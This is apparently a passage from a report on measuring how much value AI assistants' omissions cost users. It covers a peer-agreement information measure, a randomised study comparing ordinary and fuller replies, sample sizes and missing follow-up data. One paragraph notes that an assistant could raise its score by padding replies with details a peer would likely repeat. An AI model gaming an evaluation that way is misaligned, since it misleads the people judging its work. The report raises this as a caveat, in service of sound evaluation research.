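Telling people more facts also doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers coded 294 conversations in which a human or an AI advised people on a decision involving real money and a charity. The odds of sharing facts about the charity were almost four times as high for one kind of adviser as for the other, but neither kind changed people's choices.

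An auditor can test whether a missing fact changes the decision by adding the fact back and rerunning the decision, as in the study of company filings. To work out how much the change is worth, the auditor also needs to know the payoffs and outcomes.

### Measuring information without known answers

Some researchers try to measure information directly, without deciding which facts are material or knowing the right answer. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tests whether a language model can tell that two replies came from the same source. If two assistants summarise the same document faithfully, their summaries should share details that summaries of different documents do not.

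For replies X and Y, the measure is

I(X; Y) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x) P(y)|

where the sum covers every possible pair of replies. P(x, y) is the probability of getting the pair from the same source, and P(x)P(y) is the probability of getting it from two sources picked independently. The measure is 0 if the replies have nothing to do with each other, and it approaches 1 if each reply identifies its source among many.

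Nobody can list every possible reply, so Robertson and Koyejo estimate the measure from the model's guesses:

score = share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1

If the model recognises 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the score is 0.7. Apart from sampling error, the score can't exceed the true value, so a model that reads poorly can only understate the shared information, as happened with the decoder that couldn't read intervals.

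Garbling one reply can't raise the true value either, if whoever garbles it sees only that reply. An assistant therefore can't improve its expected result by blurring or dropping what it knows. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it might improve its expected result by adding useless details that the other assistant is likely to include.

They also prove a limit that favours this measure over ordinary mutual information. Suppose an estimator is given N pairs of replies, makes no assumptions about their probabilities and uses only how often each pair recurs. It can reliably certify at most about log₂(2kN²) bits of mutual information, where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. Doubling the number of pairs raises this limit by only two bits, and long texts can share far more information than the limit allows it to certify. For the measure above, the limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is almost the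 maximum of 1 even for small samples.

GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, summaries and peer reviews under about 30 different instructions, some of which called for a faithful version and others for distortion or little effort. Robertson and Koyejo checked how often a pair of faithful replies scored higher on the new measure than a pair with one faithful and one poor reply. The average over ten sets of texts was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model judged quality instead, with access to the source text, the figure was 66%. On news articles, it rated summaries written as conspiracy theories above the human reference summaries. But the new measure was barely better than chance on peer reviews, at 54%.

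The measure does not show how useful the shared information is. Suppose two assistants each describe one of 100 cars by its registration number and say nothing about its condition. Their replies match perfectly, so the measure is 0.99, but the replies are worthless to the buyer. Suppose instead that both assistants say only "buy" or "don't buy" and are always right. These replies give the wary buyer the full value of disclosure, but the measure is only 0.5 because half of the cars are sound.

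It also works poorly for finding omissions that assistants have in common. If both leave out the same caveat, their replies won't show that it is missing. Robertson and Koyejo say that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and should not be used alone to rank systems.

### A randomised disclosure study

To find out what an omission costs, a developer could give some users a fuller reply and compare how they fare. Tannenbaum suggests recruiting people at the start of a real purchase, following them up with their consent and randomly assigning the kind of help they get. Adapted to measure lost information, the study could work like this:

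1. Choose a kind of decision with a checkable outcome, such as buying a used car. Sample past conversations where the developer stored the source material, find what the replies left out, and use this to write instructions for a fuller reply.
2. Recruit new users who ask the same kind of question. Before they see any advice, ask what they would choose now and what they stand to gain or lose.
3. Have the assistant read the sources once and write both its ordinary reply and the fuller one from the same material. Check that the fuller reply is accurate.
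4. Show each user one of the two replies at random, and store both.
5. After a period fixed in advance, find out what each user chose and how it turned out.
6. Compare the average payoffs of the two groups.

The difference in step 6 is the average value lost per user. To express that loss as a share of the value the fuller reply would have added, the researcher also needs to know how users would have done without advice, so step 2 records their initial choice. Suppose those initial choices would have earned an average of 0.05 per car, while users earn 0.15 with the ordinary reply and 0.25 with the fuller reply. The fuller reply adds 0.20 and the ordinary reply adds only 0.10, so the ordinary reply loses 50% of the available value.

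This is a loss for real users, who may skim or misread a long reply. If users do no better with the fuller reply than with the ordinary one, the fuller reply may contain nothing more of value, or users may have failed to use what it added. Asking them a few questions about the added facts would help distinguish these explanations.

### How many users the study needs

Suppose 30% of users buy the car after the ordinary reply, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 35% with the fuller one. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's power), each group needs

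n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275)/0.0025, or about 1,370 users per group.

Detecting a change in payoffs can take many more users, because a few expensive mistakes can shift the average a lot. If wary buyers choose as they did in the earlier record of 100 cars, buying 35 sound cars and 5 faulty ones, detecting an improvement of 0.05 in the average payoff per car would take about 7,100 users per group.

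The study also becomes less sensitive if many users get similar information from either reply. Suppose the fuller reply adds something relevant in only a fifth of conversations and raises the purchase rate by 5 percentage points in those. The average rise over all conversations is then 1 point, which would take about 33,000 users per group to detect. The researcher can instead compare the two drafts before assigning users to groups and include only the conversations where the drafts differ. This takes 1,370 users per group, found by screening about 13,700 conversations. The researcher then multiplies the measured loss by one fifth to get the average over all conversations.

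Assigning replies after the user has asked a question avoids a problem that Chen and colleagues faced. Only 17% of the patients they offered the chatbot used it, so the average effect of the offer was about a sixth of the effect on those who did. If only 17% of users saw the reply assigned to them, detecting the same 5-point effect would take about 46,000 users per group.

### Follow-up questions and missing outcomes

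A user who gets a short reply may ask for what is missing, so the researcher should count the whole conversation as part of the assistant's advice and keep everyone in their original group. Excluding users who ask follow-up questions would mean the groups were no longer comparable, because the first reply affects who asks. The log should also record how long each conversation took, because a user who recovers a missing fact after ten questions has lost time even if the decision is unchanged.

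Random assignment ensures that both replies are tested on the same mix of questions, but users still choose what to ask, so the result applies to people who bring this kind of decision to this assistant. It may not hold for someone who never thinks to ask about the brakes, or for users of another assistant.

Missing outcomes can make even a large study uninformative. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for the follow-up, but in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 (37%) returned. Suppose that, among users who answer, 30% of one group and 35% of the other bought the car. If 5% of each group is missing and nothing is known about them, the true difference in purchase rates could be anywhere from −0.25 to 9.75 percentage points. If only 37% answer, it could be anywhere from −61 to 65 points.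 Assuming that missing users resemble the others narrows these ranges, but that assumption may be wrong because people who regret a purchase may be more or less willing to answer.

Sales records and hospital files reduce this problem because they don't depend on users' replies. However, they often omit the outcome of the option a user rejected. For used cars, the researcher could pay a mechanic to inspect a random sample of the cars users asked about, whether or not they bought them. Without such evidence, the researcher can only use the purchases to put bounds on the loss, like those inferred from users' choices.

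Linking conversations to purchases or medical files also makes people easier to identify, even after their names are removed. Users should agree to the linking before the study begins. The developer can keep the conversations on its own systems and release only the labels, as Tannenbaum did with annotations that contain no conversation text.

Participants' consent may not justify leaving a known danger out of the ordinary reply. If the fuller draft mentions a failed brake test, both groups should hear about it before they drive the car. Some of the most harmful omissions therefore cannot be part of the randomised comparison, and the researcher has to estimate their harm from replayed decisions or past cases.
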